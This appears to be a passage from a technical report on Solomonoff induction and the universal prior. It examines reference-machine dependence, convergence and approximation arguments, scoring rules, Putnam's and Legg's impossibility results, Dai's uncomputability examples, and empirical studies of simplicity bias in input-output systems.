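Without a neutral machine, we can restrict ourselves to conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it does not depend on which universal machine is used. It points out that theorems in algorithmic information theory already have this form. But the restriction is severe for forecasts, because for any run of ones we have seen, however long, some universal machine makes a zero the more likely next bit.

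Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the differences between machines disappear as the data grow. If the two machines are fixed and the process is computable, this is true, with probability 1, of their next-bit forecasts. Sterkenburg derives this kind of convergence from a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which requires only that the prior give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process.

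If the process is a fair coin, the difference between the two forecasts approaches zero except on a set of sequences with total probability zero. No program outputs any of these exceptional sequences, because when a program determines the whole sequence, both forecasts for the bit that actually comes next approach 1.

The two priors can make nearly the same predictions and still assign very different probabilities to the whole record. If every observation is a 1, the probabilities that M_A and M_B assign to the record approach different positive limits, and the ratio between these limits may be enormous. Yet after many observations, both priors assign a probability close to 1 to the next observation also being a 1.

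We also can't tell from the theorem when the forecasts will agree. Using machine C leads to 1,000 wrong guesses, and using a similar machine can lead to a million. Every such machine eventually forecasts well, but for any finite record there is a universal machine whose forecasts were wrong throughout. Convergence, like the invariance theorem, therefore doesn't help much with a dispute over a record that is already complete.

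### Approximations that never agree

The convergence reply also depends on using M itself, which no computer can do. Defenders usually answer that we can use computable approximations to M. Sterkenburg reports an argument by Neth (2023) that these two replies do not work together, because the forecasts that converge are not computable and computable approximations to them may never converge.

An example based on Putnam's argument shows why. Let P be any computable approximation to M, and let D be the computable sequence that Putnam would construct to defeat P. Let Q be an even mixture of P and the hypothesis that the data will be D. Q is then computable too.

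Suppose the data turn out to be D. P never gives the next bit a probability above 50 per cent. Q starts with a weight of one half on D, and after ten bits this weight is at least 99.9 per cent. The forecasts of P and Q therefore stay far apart for ever, even though a program can print D. Any two versions of M would eventually agree in their forecasts of D.

Accepting only approximations that give probability zero to the same events would guarantee that they come to agree, but only by making them all rule out a computable sequence in advance. P gives the endless sequence D probability zero, so all the other accepted approximations would have to do the same, even though the universal prior was supposed to rule out no computable sequence.

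Defenders must therefore choose between incomputable forecasts that converge and computable ones that may always differ. Neth's argument doesn't show that sensible approximations usually disagree. Two programs that search for short explanations in similar languages may agree on all the data anyone will ever give them. But their agreement would be due to the particular programs and data, not the convergence theorem.

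Sterkenburg raises the further difficulty that every computable prediction method approximates some universal prior. Suppose the method always predicts the opposite of the last bit. We can build a universal machine that runs this method if the program begins with a 0, and runs ordinary programs only after a long prefix. This is machine B again, with the method in the role of F. If we approximate M on this machine by trying only programs shorter than the prefix, the method is the only one left. Raising the length limit would eventually recover the full prior, so this counts as an approximation in the usual sense.

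Calling a successful method an approximation to the universal prior therefore doesn't explain why it succeeds, because unsuccessful methods fit the same description. The description is informative only if we specify the machine and the limits on length and running time. Sterkenburg thinks arguments for a particular machine or approximation "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". An inductive bias is a tendency to expect some patterns rather than others before seeing the data. He recommends that researchers examine the biases of their methods directly.

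This objection applies to advice and explanations that invoke "the" universal prior without specifying a reference machine. It is weaker against someone who fixes an ordinary programming language in advance and finds that short programs in it predict well. That finding would be evidence about that language and those data, and we could test it on new data.

### The machine as a prior

Subjective Bayesians can accept all of this. In their view, a prior states someone's initial assumptions, which logic alone cannot justify, and choosing a machine is one way to state them. The representation theorem supports this view, because every suitable set of weights corresponds to a universal machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* suggests that the machine may encode what the observer knows. It also reports that Solomonoff found an objective universal device but rejected it because it contained no prior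 information and he considered subjectivity a necessary feature of the theory.

On this view, machine B is a legitimate choice for someone who considers F as likely as everything else put together. Anyone else can reject it as a poor description of their own beliefs. This removes the need for a neutral machine, but it weakens the claim that simple processes dominate prediction. The claim now applies only to processes that are simple on a given person's machine, and someone with other assumptions may rank the same processes differently.

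Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), who are proponents of the universal prior, develop a version of this view in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They replace absolute simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information a forecaster already has. Their machine has a second input, called an oracle, that contains this information. If the forecaster is a program connected to the internet, the oracle might hold the contents of its disks and a copy of the web. Programs run on the machine can look things up in the oracle, so a program's length measures only the information it adds to the oracle.

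They illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no other information has to store the whole text, perhaps compressed, but someone with an internet connection needs only a short command to download it. Programming languages work the same way. If the oracle holds a trillion files and one of them is an interpreter, a program can specify the interpreter's address in at most 79 bits of the paper's code. That address, plus a fixed instruction for looking it up, replaces the 3,064 bits that an ordinary computer needs for a binary lambda calculus interpreter.

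Their main theorem bounds the regret of a universal predictor with access to the oracle. Let P be any other predictor. On any given record, the universal predictor's regret against P is at most a constant plus the number of bits by which its log loss would fall if we added P's program to the oracle. The older bound was the length of P's program. If that program contains a billion random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound includes all of them and the new one includes almost none.

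The proof is short, because a universal predictor with access to P's program does at least as well as P, up to a constant. The theorem therefore equates the regret with the information that P has and the forecaster lacks, but doesn't specify the amount. For a simulated human expert, it might be a few bits or several million, and we could not calculate it before seeing the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing, so a forecaster who lacks it cannot reliably make up the difference.

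They conclude that the choice of the underlying machine matters little, because any better machine available to the forecaster is already in the oracle. This argument works well for large interpreters, but it doesn't remove the constant in the theorem, which still depends on the underlying machine. They suggest choosing a machine that keeps the constant small. They also accept that universal priors can distribute probability in any way over sequences of a given length.

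The arrangement of the oracle matters too. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible 410-page book. The library is useless because directions to a particular book are as long as the book itself, unless the librarians have put some books in places that are easy to describe. Similarly, with the same code for addresses, a hypothesis at the first address in the oracle has a 78-bit advantage over one at the trillionth, or odds of about 3 × 10^23 to 1. A forecaster who uses an engineer's oracle also adopts the odds set by its arrangement.

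The proposal is most useful when people already share most of their information. Two physicists with the same textbooks and software can measure the complexity of both their hypotheses on nearly the same reference machine, and neither has to include definitions of calculus or a programming language in their program. They also have to fix the machine and its oracle before they see the record they want to explain. If the oracle already contains the record, a program can copy it by specifying only its address, and this program will seem simpler than many genuine laws.

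## Checking the scoring rule and the kind of sequence

The regret theorem limits log loss on every sequence, including those no program could generate, but the limits on wrong guesses assume that the data come from a computable process. To see how much this matters, we can compare a forecaster who uses M with a computable rival on the same endless sequence under different scoring rules.

### Log loss and betting

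Under log loss, a rival with a d-bit description can finish at most d bits ahead of the universal predictor. *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a short LessWrong post, says this holds "even if the universe is uncomputable and loves the human".

Suppose both players start with one dollar and bet on each bit at even odds, without going into debt. A forecaster can split the whole bankroll between 0 and 1 in proportion to the probabilities they assign. The stake on the right bit doubles and the other is lost, so each round multiplies the bankroll by twice the probability the forecaster gave to the actual bit. If the forecaster gives 1 a probability of 75 per cent, a 1 turns one dollar into $1.50 and a 0 turns it into 50 cents.

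After n rounds the bankroll is 2^n × P(x) dollars, which is 2 to the power of the forecaster's log-loss gain over coin-flipping, in bits. A constant difference in bits therefore becomes a constant factor in money. A rival with a 20-bit description can end up at most about a million times richer than the forecaster who uses M, but the difference in dollars can still grow without limit if both bankrolls keep growing.

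### Forced guesses on a hostile sequence

In the mailing-list discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a game in which each player has to name the next bit. Suppose a right guess wins a dollar, a wrong one loses a dollar, and players may go into debt. Our forecaster always names the bit with the higher probability under M, and the next bit in the sequence is always the other one.

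The forecaster loses a dollar in every round. The sequence is well defined, but no program can produce it, because a K-bit program would limit the forecaster to K wrong guesses. Two rivals bet on the same sequence, one who always says 0 and one who always says 1. Each wins what the other loses, so after every round at least one of them has not lost money overall.

Each rival's lead over the forecaster also grows without limit. The rival who always predicts 0 wins a dollar at each 0 and loses one at each 1, while the forecaster loses a dollar every time. This rival's lead is therefore two dollars for every 0 so far. The sequence must contain infinitely many 0s, because after enough 1s in a row M would give another 1 the higher probability, and the next bit would be a 0. The same argument works for the rival who always predicts 1.

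We can also estimate how well the rivals do. M gives each bit of the hostile sequence a probability of at most 50 per cent, so it never gains over coin-flipping. A computable predictor can therefore gain no more bits than the length of its own description. Consider a 30-bit predictor that always gives a 1 a probability of 51 per cent. If 51 per cent of the bits were 1s, it would gain about 0.00029 bits per round and pass its 30-bit limit after about 104,000 rounds. From then on, 1s can never make up more than 51 per cent of all the bits so far, and the same argument applies to 0s. Each constant guesser has therefore lost at most two cents per round on average, while the forecaster has lost a dollar per round. Repeating the argument with percentages closer to 50, such as 50.1, shows that the limit on the guessers' average loss falls towards zero over more rounds.

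### Why the probabilities drift to 50 per cent

M's probabilities have to approach 50 per cent on this hostile sequence, so M does not stay confident and wrong. Suppose coin-flipping has a 10-bit description. Coin-flipping loses exactly one bit per round and M loses at least one, but M's total loss can be at most 10 bits higher, however long the sequence continues. Each time M gives the actual bit a probability of 40 per cent, it loses 0.32 bits more than coin-flipping, so this can happen at most 31 times. At 49 per cent the extra loss is 0.029 bits, so that can happen at most 343 times.

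This happens because hypotheses that favor the wrong bits keep losing weight in the mixture, until the biases of those that remain roughly cancel out. Coin-flipping never loses weight, because it gives every bit of the sequence at least as much probability as M does.

Forcing the forecaster to guess hides this change. If M gives a 1 a probability of 50.0001 per cent, the forecaster expects to win two millionths of a dollar by guessing 1. If the bit is a 0, the extra log loss is about three millionths of a bit, but the wrong guess still costs a dollar. The forecaster would lose the same amount if M were certain of a 1, and the sequence is built so that whichever bit M favours is always wrong.

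Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made this point in his replies to Dai. He compared the game to a series of doors with a lady or a tiger behind each, arranged so that a given decision process always picks the tiger. Almost any other process would do better, including always choosing the door on the right. He asked whether such examples only work by assuming an adversary more intelligent than the player. I think this is fair, because for every deterministic guesser there is a sequence that makes all its guesses wrong, so the example gives no reason to replace M with another deterministic guesser. But the example does show that a guarantee about probabilities need not carry over to all-or-nothing decisions.

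### Guessing at random

A player can limit the damage from the hostile sequence by guessing at random, provided the sequence depends on the player's probabilities and not on the outcome of each random choice. If the player guesses 1 with the probability M gives it, the chance of guessing right approaches 50 per cent as M's probability does. If coin-flipping has a 10-bit description, the expected loss over the infinite sequence is less than seven dollars.

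On some other sequences, though, matching M's probabilities can earn less than always guessing the more likely bit. If 75 per cent of the bits are 1s, always saying 1 earns 50 cents per round and matching earns only 25. A better method, multiplicative weights, gives each computable strategy a starting weight, reduces it by a fixed factor whenever the strategy guesses wrong, and picks a strategy at random in proportion to the current weights. Over a million rounds, with a suitable factor, its expected winnings are at most about $5,300 below those of any strategy that starts with a weight of 2^-20, or about half a cent per round.

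Even with randomising, the unavoidable gap grows with the square root of the number of rounds, although the gap per round tends to zero. Some defenders of M therefore overstate the case when they claim that randomising brings the gap down to a constant, as under log loss. If the bits are fair coin tosses, every player expects to break even, but after a million tosses the luckier of the two constant guessers is about $800 ahead on average. So on some sequence of a million bits, a constant guesser must beat the randomiser's expected winnings by at least that much.

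*How Many Strings Are Easy to Predict?* (Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin, 2005) gives a general test for whether a scoring rule allows a constant limit. Each possible forecast is plotted as a point with coordinates β^a and β^b, where a is the penalty if the bit is 0, b is the penalty if the bit is 1, and β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. These points, together with all points that represent worse penalties, form a region. If the region is convex for some β, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the rule is "mixable". Averaging several forecasters' points then always gives a point that a single forecast can match or beat, which the proof of the regret theorem requires.

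With β equal to one half, a forecast under log loss maps to its two probabilities. These points form a straight line, and the region below it is a triangle, which is convex, so log loss is mixable. Squared error is mixable too. For random guessing, the penalties are the chances of a wrong guess, and the points form a curve that bends inwards, so the region isn't convex for any β. Under some conditions on computability, only mixable rules have a universal predictor that stays within a constant of every rival.

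The claim that few strings are predictable also holds for any mixable scoring rule that treats 0 and 1 alike and meets a smoothness condition. Kalnishkan and colleagues prove that the share of strings on which a predictor beats the best constant forecast by m points shrinks exponentially with m. For squared error, that share is at most e^(-2m), so a given predictor can gain 10 points on at most about one string in 485 million.

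Randomising also fails if one choice affects every later payoff. Suppose the first guess decides whether the player wins or loses a dollar in every later round. If an adversary chooses the first bit, a player who guesses at random expects to break even at best, while one of the two constant guessers earns a dollar per round for ever. As with the dogmatic priors of the previous section, the player can never use what they learned from the first mistake.

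### Putnam's diagonal argument

Unlike the sequence that defeats M, the sequence that defeats a computable predictor is itself computable. Putnam used this fact against Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which he interpreted as an attempt to design a universal learning machine. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, states Putnam's two requirements for such a machine: it must converge to any true computable hypothesis, and it must be computable. No predictor P can meet both. If P is computable, the construction from the start of the report gives a program that contains P and always writes a bit to which P gives a probability of one half or less, so P never converges to the computable hypothesis that generates the sequence.

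If we can only approximate P's probabilities, we can use a more accurate approximation at each step, and P will do at most negligibly better than coin-flipping.

Carnap could have rejected the first requirement. One of Putnam's examples was a law that puts red objects at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it, and that he was interested only in laws under which each outcome depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. That restriction avoids the proof, since a computable predictor can learn every deterministic law of that kind. But the resulting method cannot learn the prime-number law even from a million examples, and Putnam thought that ordinary scientific methods could.

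Putnam believed that one such method escaped his argument. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and we accept the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, we will eventually accept and keep it. Sterkenburg replies that this is only a framework until we specify where the proposals come from. If a program supplies them, the procedure is computable, and Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence whose law the program never proposes. The same applies to a Bayesian mixture, with its list of predictors in place of the proposals.

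M satisfies the first requirement and fails the second. Sterkenburg shows that M also fails a weaker version of the second, which requires only a program that produces better and better lower bounds on M's forecasts. If such a program existed, we could write 1s until it showed that M gave the next 1 a probability above one half, then write a 0 and start again. Each 0 would eventually come, because M learns every computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever. The result would be a computable sequence on which M went wrong infinitely often, which is impossible.

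### How complex a powerful predictor must be

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, but one might still learn all the simple ones. Legg examines this possibility in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, however late that point comes.

Some simple predictors learn very complex sequences. A predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. But to learn every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate, a predictor needs to be about n bits long.

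Legg first shows that a predictor of roughly this length exists. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print endless sequences. The predictor stores h. To predict the next bit after seeing k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then outputs the last of those bits from the first program that matches the data. For a large enough k, only the h endless programs print that many bits, so the predictor eventually settles on a correct one. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log2(n + 1) bits, so for an n of 1,000 the predictor's length is about 1,021 bits plus a fixed number for the instructions.

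The proof that no much shorter predictor works takes three steps:

1. Let p be a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of at most n bits.
2. Put p inside a program that runs it on the bits so far, prints the opposite of its guess, and repeats. If this wrapper takes c bits, the resulting sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c.
3. Since p gets every bit of this sequence wrong, the sequence must have a complexity above n. K(p) is therefore greater than n − c.

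The additive constant enters in the second step. On an ordinary machine, a short program can reverse one bit and repeat, so c may be around 50. A predictor that learns all sequences of up to 1,000 bits must then have more than 950 bits itself. Legg notes that the same proof works for measures of complexity that include running time or memory, as long as reversing a bit adds little to the measure.

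On a rigged machine, the constant c can make Legg's theorem uninformative. Suppose a one-bit program always prints 0 and every other program needs a 980-bit prefix, as on machine B in the previous section. Then the only sequence with a complexity of 980 bits or less is the endless sequence of zeros, and a one-bit predictor learns it. Legg's theorem still holds, because the wrapper also needs the prefix, so c is at least 980.

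The result also depends on sequences that take an enormous time to compute. Suppose that, after some point, a program always prints the nth bit of a sequence within 2^n steps. Legg gives one short predictor that learns every such sequence. After seeing n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. Guessing the 101st bit this way could take around 10^60 steps, but the predictor's description is short and never changes. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore ones that nobody could generate for long in practice.

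Legg's last theorem limits what we can prove about powerful predictors. In any consistent formal system that can express such claims, when n is above some limit, no proof can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Legg puts this limit at around 1,000 for reasonable systems and machines. If there were such a proof, a short program could search for it and print the predictor. That program would need only about log2 n bits plus a constant, but the predictor must have a complexity of almost n. We can build the predictor if we have h, but we can't verify that a proposed value of h is right.

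### Short descriptions that no program can use

Putnam and Legg judge M by its own standard, which counts only programs as descriptions. Dai questions that standard. He sees no reason to assume that the universe is computable, and argues that no prior could cover everything we can describe.

Dai's argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest integer not definable in fewer than a given number of words", a phrase that seems to define the integer in very few words. Let P be any probability distribution, and let x be the first object, in some fixed order, whose probability under P is below 2^-1,000. Dai uses a far smaller threshold, but this one is enough to show the problem. At most 2^1,000 objects can have a probability of 2^-1,000 or more, so x exists. This description of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a reasonable probability, but P gives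 it less than 2^-1,000.

If P is computable, a program can find x, and the argument shows again that no computable prior is universal. If P is a universal prior, no program can use the sentence to find x. In that case x has a short description in English but no short program, so the prior's definition requires x to have low probability. The paradox therefore reveals no inconsistency in the universal prior, which is defined by programs and not by every description we can give in English.

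Dai also gives a version that doesn't use description length. He starts with any distribution P and a series of rapidly shrinking thresholds. For each n, his new distribution gives a probability of 1/3^n to the first object whose probability under P is below the nth threshold. The ratio of this new probability to the probability under P grows without bound as n increases, so P does not dominate the new distribution. Defining the new distribution takes a slightly more powerful language than defining P, and the same construction then works against the new distribution. Sterkenburg finds a similar regress for predictors. If predictors can use a source of uncomputable answers, Putnam's proof applies again at the higher level.

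Yudkowsky answered that the universal prior only has to match every computable way of reasoning about the universe, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. A physicist who believes in uncomputable laws still reaches that belief, and any forecasts based on it, by a computable process, so those forecasts are already in the mixture. Dai accepted that such a belief would not help a computable person beat M at prediction. Abram Demski, another participant, replied that other uncomputable distributions dominate M, so M is not the only distribution that can match every computable reasoner.

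### Busy Beaver numbers

Dai had earlier given a more concrete example in response to Yudkowsky's post *Complexity and Intelligence*. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n internal states can take before it stops. These numbers grow faster than any computable function. Suppose the data consist of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. During a long enough run of ones, M assigns almost no probability to another zero ever appearing, while a mathematician who suspects the pattern would keep expecting one.

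The mathematician is right that another zero will eventually come, and can claim a better answer than M only on that question. The next-bit score doesn't measure it, and knowing it doesn't help with forecasting the next bit. By the end of the hundredth run, someone who gives a zero a probability of about 1/N after N ones will lose at least log2 BB(100) bits, a number too large to write out. M will lose at most about 1,730 bits plus a constant, because a short program can generate all the runs up to that point from the instructions for the 100-state machine that takes longest to halt, which take about 1,730 bits. The program runs that machine to find BB(100), then runs all smaller machines for that many steps to find the earlier numbers.

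Dai then proposed a betting game that needs no adversary. The runs of ones have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), and so on. In each round, a bet on 0 pays one unit if the bit is a 0, and a bet on 1 always pays 2^-100. A person who recognises the pattern always bets on 1, because the next zero is too far away to be worth guessing. A forecaster who uses M bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2^-100. After a run of BB(2^n) ones, M does this at rounds that are easy to specify, such as twice that number, and these bets lose. The losses recur in every run, so the person's lead grows without limit.

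But the lead is small compared with the winnings. The probabilities of a zero at different rounds must have a small sum, so each early run contains on the order of 2^100 bad bets. Each bad bet loses 2^-100, for a total of a few units per run. In the later runs, both players win far more from their bets on 1.

Dai anticipated the objection that the bad bets would become too rare, and suggested run lengths that grow slowly. Each run length is the smallest number whose complexity, given the earlier lengths, exceeds 100 bits. The bad bets then stay frequent, but this sequence is again designed around what is hard for the predictor. It also depends on the reference machine, since changing the machine can easily move a number's complexity across the 100-bit threshold.

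A different example doesn't depend on the sequence. Dai imagines someone who believes the next bit has a 1/BB(100) probability of being 0 and who would win BB(101) for correctly guessing 0. This person can prove the bet is worth taking without being able to calculate either number. The regret theorem covers only rivals whose probabilities a program can calculate, so it does not apply here. But nobody in the discussion had a general method for choosing between bets when no such proof is available.

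Someone with a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program stops, could predict a sequence of halting answers perfectly, while M would fall behind without limit. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't cover this case, because a person with an oracle is no longer a computable reasoner. M can still use the oracle's answers if they appear in the data before the bits they help predict, because "copy the oracle's answer" is a computable rule and has weight in the mixture.

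It is less clear how anyone would come to trust such a device. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical light in the sky that flashes the answers to halting problems. Someone who couldn't already solve those problems couldn't tell from the flashes alone that the answers were right, and would have to trust the light from the start. Waiting can never confirm that a program runs forever, though it eventually exposes a false claim when the program stops.

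## Testing the claim on systems that can be run

Nobody can compute M, but we can feed random inputs to a computable system and count how often each output appears. If the frequent outputs are also the simple ones, the system shows simplicity bias. True complexity can't be computed either, so experimenters estimate it, usually with a compression method.

### An upper limit for simple systems

For a universal machine fed random programs, Levin's theorem ties the probability of an output to 2^-K from above and below. A program that predicts how a molecule folds is not a universal machine, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, show that the upper half of the result survives. Suppose a random input gives the output x with probability P(x):

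1. A short program that contains the system can run it on every possible input and list all the outputs with their probabilities.
2. Using this list, the program can give each output a code of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits, much as in arithmetic coding.
3. The program and the code together describe x, so K(x) is at most −log2 P(x) + c, where the constant c includes the length of the system's own description. Rearranged, P(x) is at most 2^(c − K(x)).

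So a complex output can't be frequent unless the system itself is complex. Dingle and colleagues also require that the system be nonlinear and have many outputs, with far more inputs than outputs. It also mustn't produce many strings like the digits of pi, which have short programs but look random to a compressor.

For practical use, they replace K(x) with an estimate K̃(x) and write the limit as

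P(x) ≲ 2^-(aK̃(x) + b).

The estimate comes from Lempel and Ziv's 1976 compression method, which counts the distinct patterns in a string. Dingle and colleagues average the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply the average by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length.

They can usually calculate a without sampling. They expect the limit to fall to about 1/N for the most complex outputs, where N is the number of possible outputs, so if b is zero, a is log2 N divided by the highest estimated complexity. In one of their systems, a model of financial trading, all 2^40 strings of 40 bits are possible and a is 0.60. The highest estimate must therefore be about 67 bits, more than the 40 bits in the string, and a corrects for this overestimate.

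The default for b is zero, but a small sample gives a better value. In three of the systems below, Dingle and colleagues found the most common complexity value in the sample and set b using the most probable output with that value. For the fourth, the biological clock, they fitted b to the data. The additive constant is therefore an estimate for one system and one compressor, and finding it doesn't require writing an interpreter.

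| System | Random input | a | b | Share of outputs that take up half of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | Sequences of 55 nucleotides | 0.32 | 3.2 | Under 0.1 per cent |
| Biological clock (nine differential equations) | Values of 15 parameters | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2 per cent |
| Financial trading model | Random fluctuations over 40 steps | 0.60 | −4.38 | 0.6 per cent |
| Plant-growth rules | Rules of up to nine symbols | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3 per cent |

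In all four systems, the frequent outputs were simple, and the slope predicted from the constant *a* matched the data well. For RNA, Dingle and colleagues call the predicted limit "remarkably good", and it was still reasonable with *b* set to zero. For the clock, most random inputs gave outputs whose probability was within a factor of 10 to 100 of the limit. The bias towards simple outputs was much less clear for RNA sequences of about ten nucleotides.

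The slopes differ greatly between systems, though. Ten more bits of estimated complexity lower the limit by a factor of 64 in the trading model, 9 for RNA and 2.5 for the plant rules. Under a universal prior, ten more bits of K lower the probability by a factor of 1,024, up to a multiplicative constant. The experiments support an exponential decline whose rate depends on the system and the compressor.

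Dingle and colleagues also built a system that breaks the rule. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, each 1 or −1, and converts each number in the result to 0 or 1 according to its sign. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but these outputs were no simpler than the rest. Describing the matrix takes about 1,024 bits, while quoting an output takes only about 32, so the constant c is too large for the limit to be useful. The matrix has the same effect as a rigged reference machine, because its particular entries determine which outputs are common.

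They then made the matrix simpler by copying its first row into every other row, shifted one place each time. Among 25,000 such 20 × 20 matrices, simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple.

### Simple outputs that are rare

The limit keeps complex outputs from being common, but simple outputs can still be rare. In *Low Complexity, Low Probability Patterns and Consequences for Algorithmic Probability Applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) found many simple outputs with probabilities far below this limit in all four data sets they examined, which came from a finite state transducer (a very limited kind of computer), World Bank economic time series, RNA folding and random polynomial curves.

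To measure the effect, they drew 10,000 pairs of outputs from each system and predicted that the simpler output in each pair would be more probable, guessing when the complexity estimates were equal. When they generated the pairs from random inputs, the predictions were right 78 to 82 per cent of the time. When they drew the pairs evenly from the list of known outputs, accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for the transducer to 80 per cent for the time series. The transducer's figure is the most reliable, because they sampled the other systems less thoroughly and probably missed many rare outputs. They attribute the errors to simple outputs that rarely occur, but ties must also cause some, since equal estimates are common and a guess is right only half the time.

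A weak compressor can't explain the rare simple outputs. If it missed a pattern, it would overstate the output's complexity, and the output would appear above the limit. More sampling doesn't remove them either, because they also occur in small systems where researchers have run every input.

A universal machine can always produce a simple string from a short program, but a more limited system may have no comparably short way to produce it. In the World Bank data, a 1 marks a value above the series' average and a 0 marks one below it. The strings 0000000011111111 and 1111111011111111 have the same estimated complexity, but the first is about a thousand times more frequent. Any steady rise produces the first string, whereas the second needs one value low enough to balance fifteen high ones. Similarly, an RNA shape with many isolated bonds may be regular but physically unstable.

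Alaskandarani and Dingle suggest several other causes. A complexity measure with too few distinct values groups unlike strings together. Some systems favour 0s over 1s, although swapping the two leaves a string's complexity unchanged. Among strings with the same low complexity, those that switched more often between 0 and 1 were much rarer in three of the four systems. They conjecture that this pattern is common in nature because change often requires energy.

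Although there are many such outputs, random inputs seldom produce them. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that the further an output lies below the limit, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Since most inputs are complex, these outputs can't have much probability in total. Alaskandarani and Dingle show that all outputs at least D bits below the limit have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−D), up to a constant factor. For D = 10, that is one in 512. The limit is therefore a good guide to the probability of a randomly generated output, but a poor guide to the probability of a simple pattern someone has thought up.

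They consider rare simple outputs a more serious problem than the choice of reference machine, because only the machine's effect fades for complex outputs. But their time series have 16 bits, the outputs of their transducers 30 and their RNA shapes 70, all shorter than the interpreters measured earlier, so the choice of machine still matters here.

### Running all the small Turing machines

Compressors give poor estimates of the complexity of short strings, which leave little room for patterns to repeat. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2014) instead ran every Turing machine of a given size on a blank tape. They counted how often each string appeared among the outputs of the machines that stopped, and took minus the base-2 logarithm of this frequency as their estimate of the string's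 complexity.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of rules. With n states and two symbols, the table has 2n entries. In each entry, the machine writes a 0 or a 1, then either stops or moves left or right and enters one of the n states, so there are 4n + 2 options per entry. This gives (4n + 2)^(2n) machines, or about 26.6 trillion for five states. Even after using symmetries to reduce that number, Soler-Toscano and colleagues needed 18 days on 25 processors for the five-state case. With six states there are about 3,600 times as many machines, so *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation Using a Reusable Code-Based Block Decomposition* (2026) says that case requires sampling or partial enumeration.

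They stopped each machine after 500 steps, because nobody had yet proved how long a five-state machine can run before halting. The cutoff seems to have missed few machines that eventually halt. In a sample they ran for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 machines halted after step 500.

The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including all but two of the 4,096 12-bit strings. Among the 7-bit strings, 1111111 and 0000000 were the most frequent, followed by strings such as 1111110 and then by 1010101 and 0101010. The least frequent included 1110100 and 0001011. This ranking matches most people's sense of which strings look simple.

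The rankings from four-state and five-state machines also agree well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over 1,832 strings (1 would mean identical order). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every four-state machine behaves like some five-state machine that never uses its fifth state, and both sets use the same formalism. Length also explains much of the order. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* reports that small machines tend to sort strings by length, and in the five-state results the 126 most frequent strings are exactly the strings of up to six bits.

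A comparison between different types of machine would be more informative. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) compares Turing machines with cellular automata, which update a row of cells at once by a fixed rule. It describes the two frequency distributions for 4-bit strings as converging and expresses the hope of defining the complexity of short strings without a constant. But in both systems, reversing a string or swapping its 0s and 1s should leave its frequency unchanged. The sixteen 4-bit strings therefore fall into only six groups, each containing strings of equal frequency, and six is too few to show that the two types of machine would agree about longer strings.

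The method also leaves out the additive constant in Levin's theorem. For instance, it gives the 11-bit string 11011011010 a complexity of 28.2 bits, while in Tromp's binary lambda calculus every 11-bit string has a program of at most 15 bits if programs don't have to mark their end. Only the ranking of strings by complexity could carry over from one machine to another.

A more basic criticism is that Levin's theorem applies to a universal machine, and a finite collection of small machines is not one. The five-state results can't satisfy the invariance theorem, which *An Additively Optimal Interpreter for Approximating Kolmogorov Prefix Complexity* treats as the test of a reference machine. Two of the 12-bit strings and every string longer than 49 bits have a frequency of zero in these results, so the formula assigns infinite complexity to a string of fifty zeros. Larger collections of machines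 would fill such gaps, but agreement between two small collections doesn't show that they are close to a universal prior.

### Penalising slow programs

M gives a program the same weight whether it finishes in a second or in a billion years. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, also penalises running time. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines the weight of an n-bit program that takes t steps as 2^(-2n)/t. Doubling the running time halves the weight, and each extra bit of length divides it by four.

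Suppose that a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both print x, but the first takes 2^30 steps (about a billion) and the second only 1,024. M gives the shorter program 1,024 times as much weight. Under the speed prior, both have a weight of 2^-70.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber use three priors to study whether we should keep looking for a shorter description of some data. These are the speed prior, the algorithmic prior (the discrete universal distribution), and the length prior, which depends only on the string's length.

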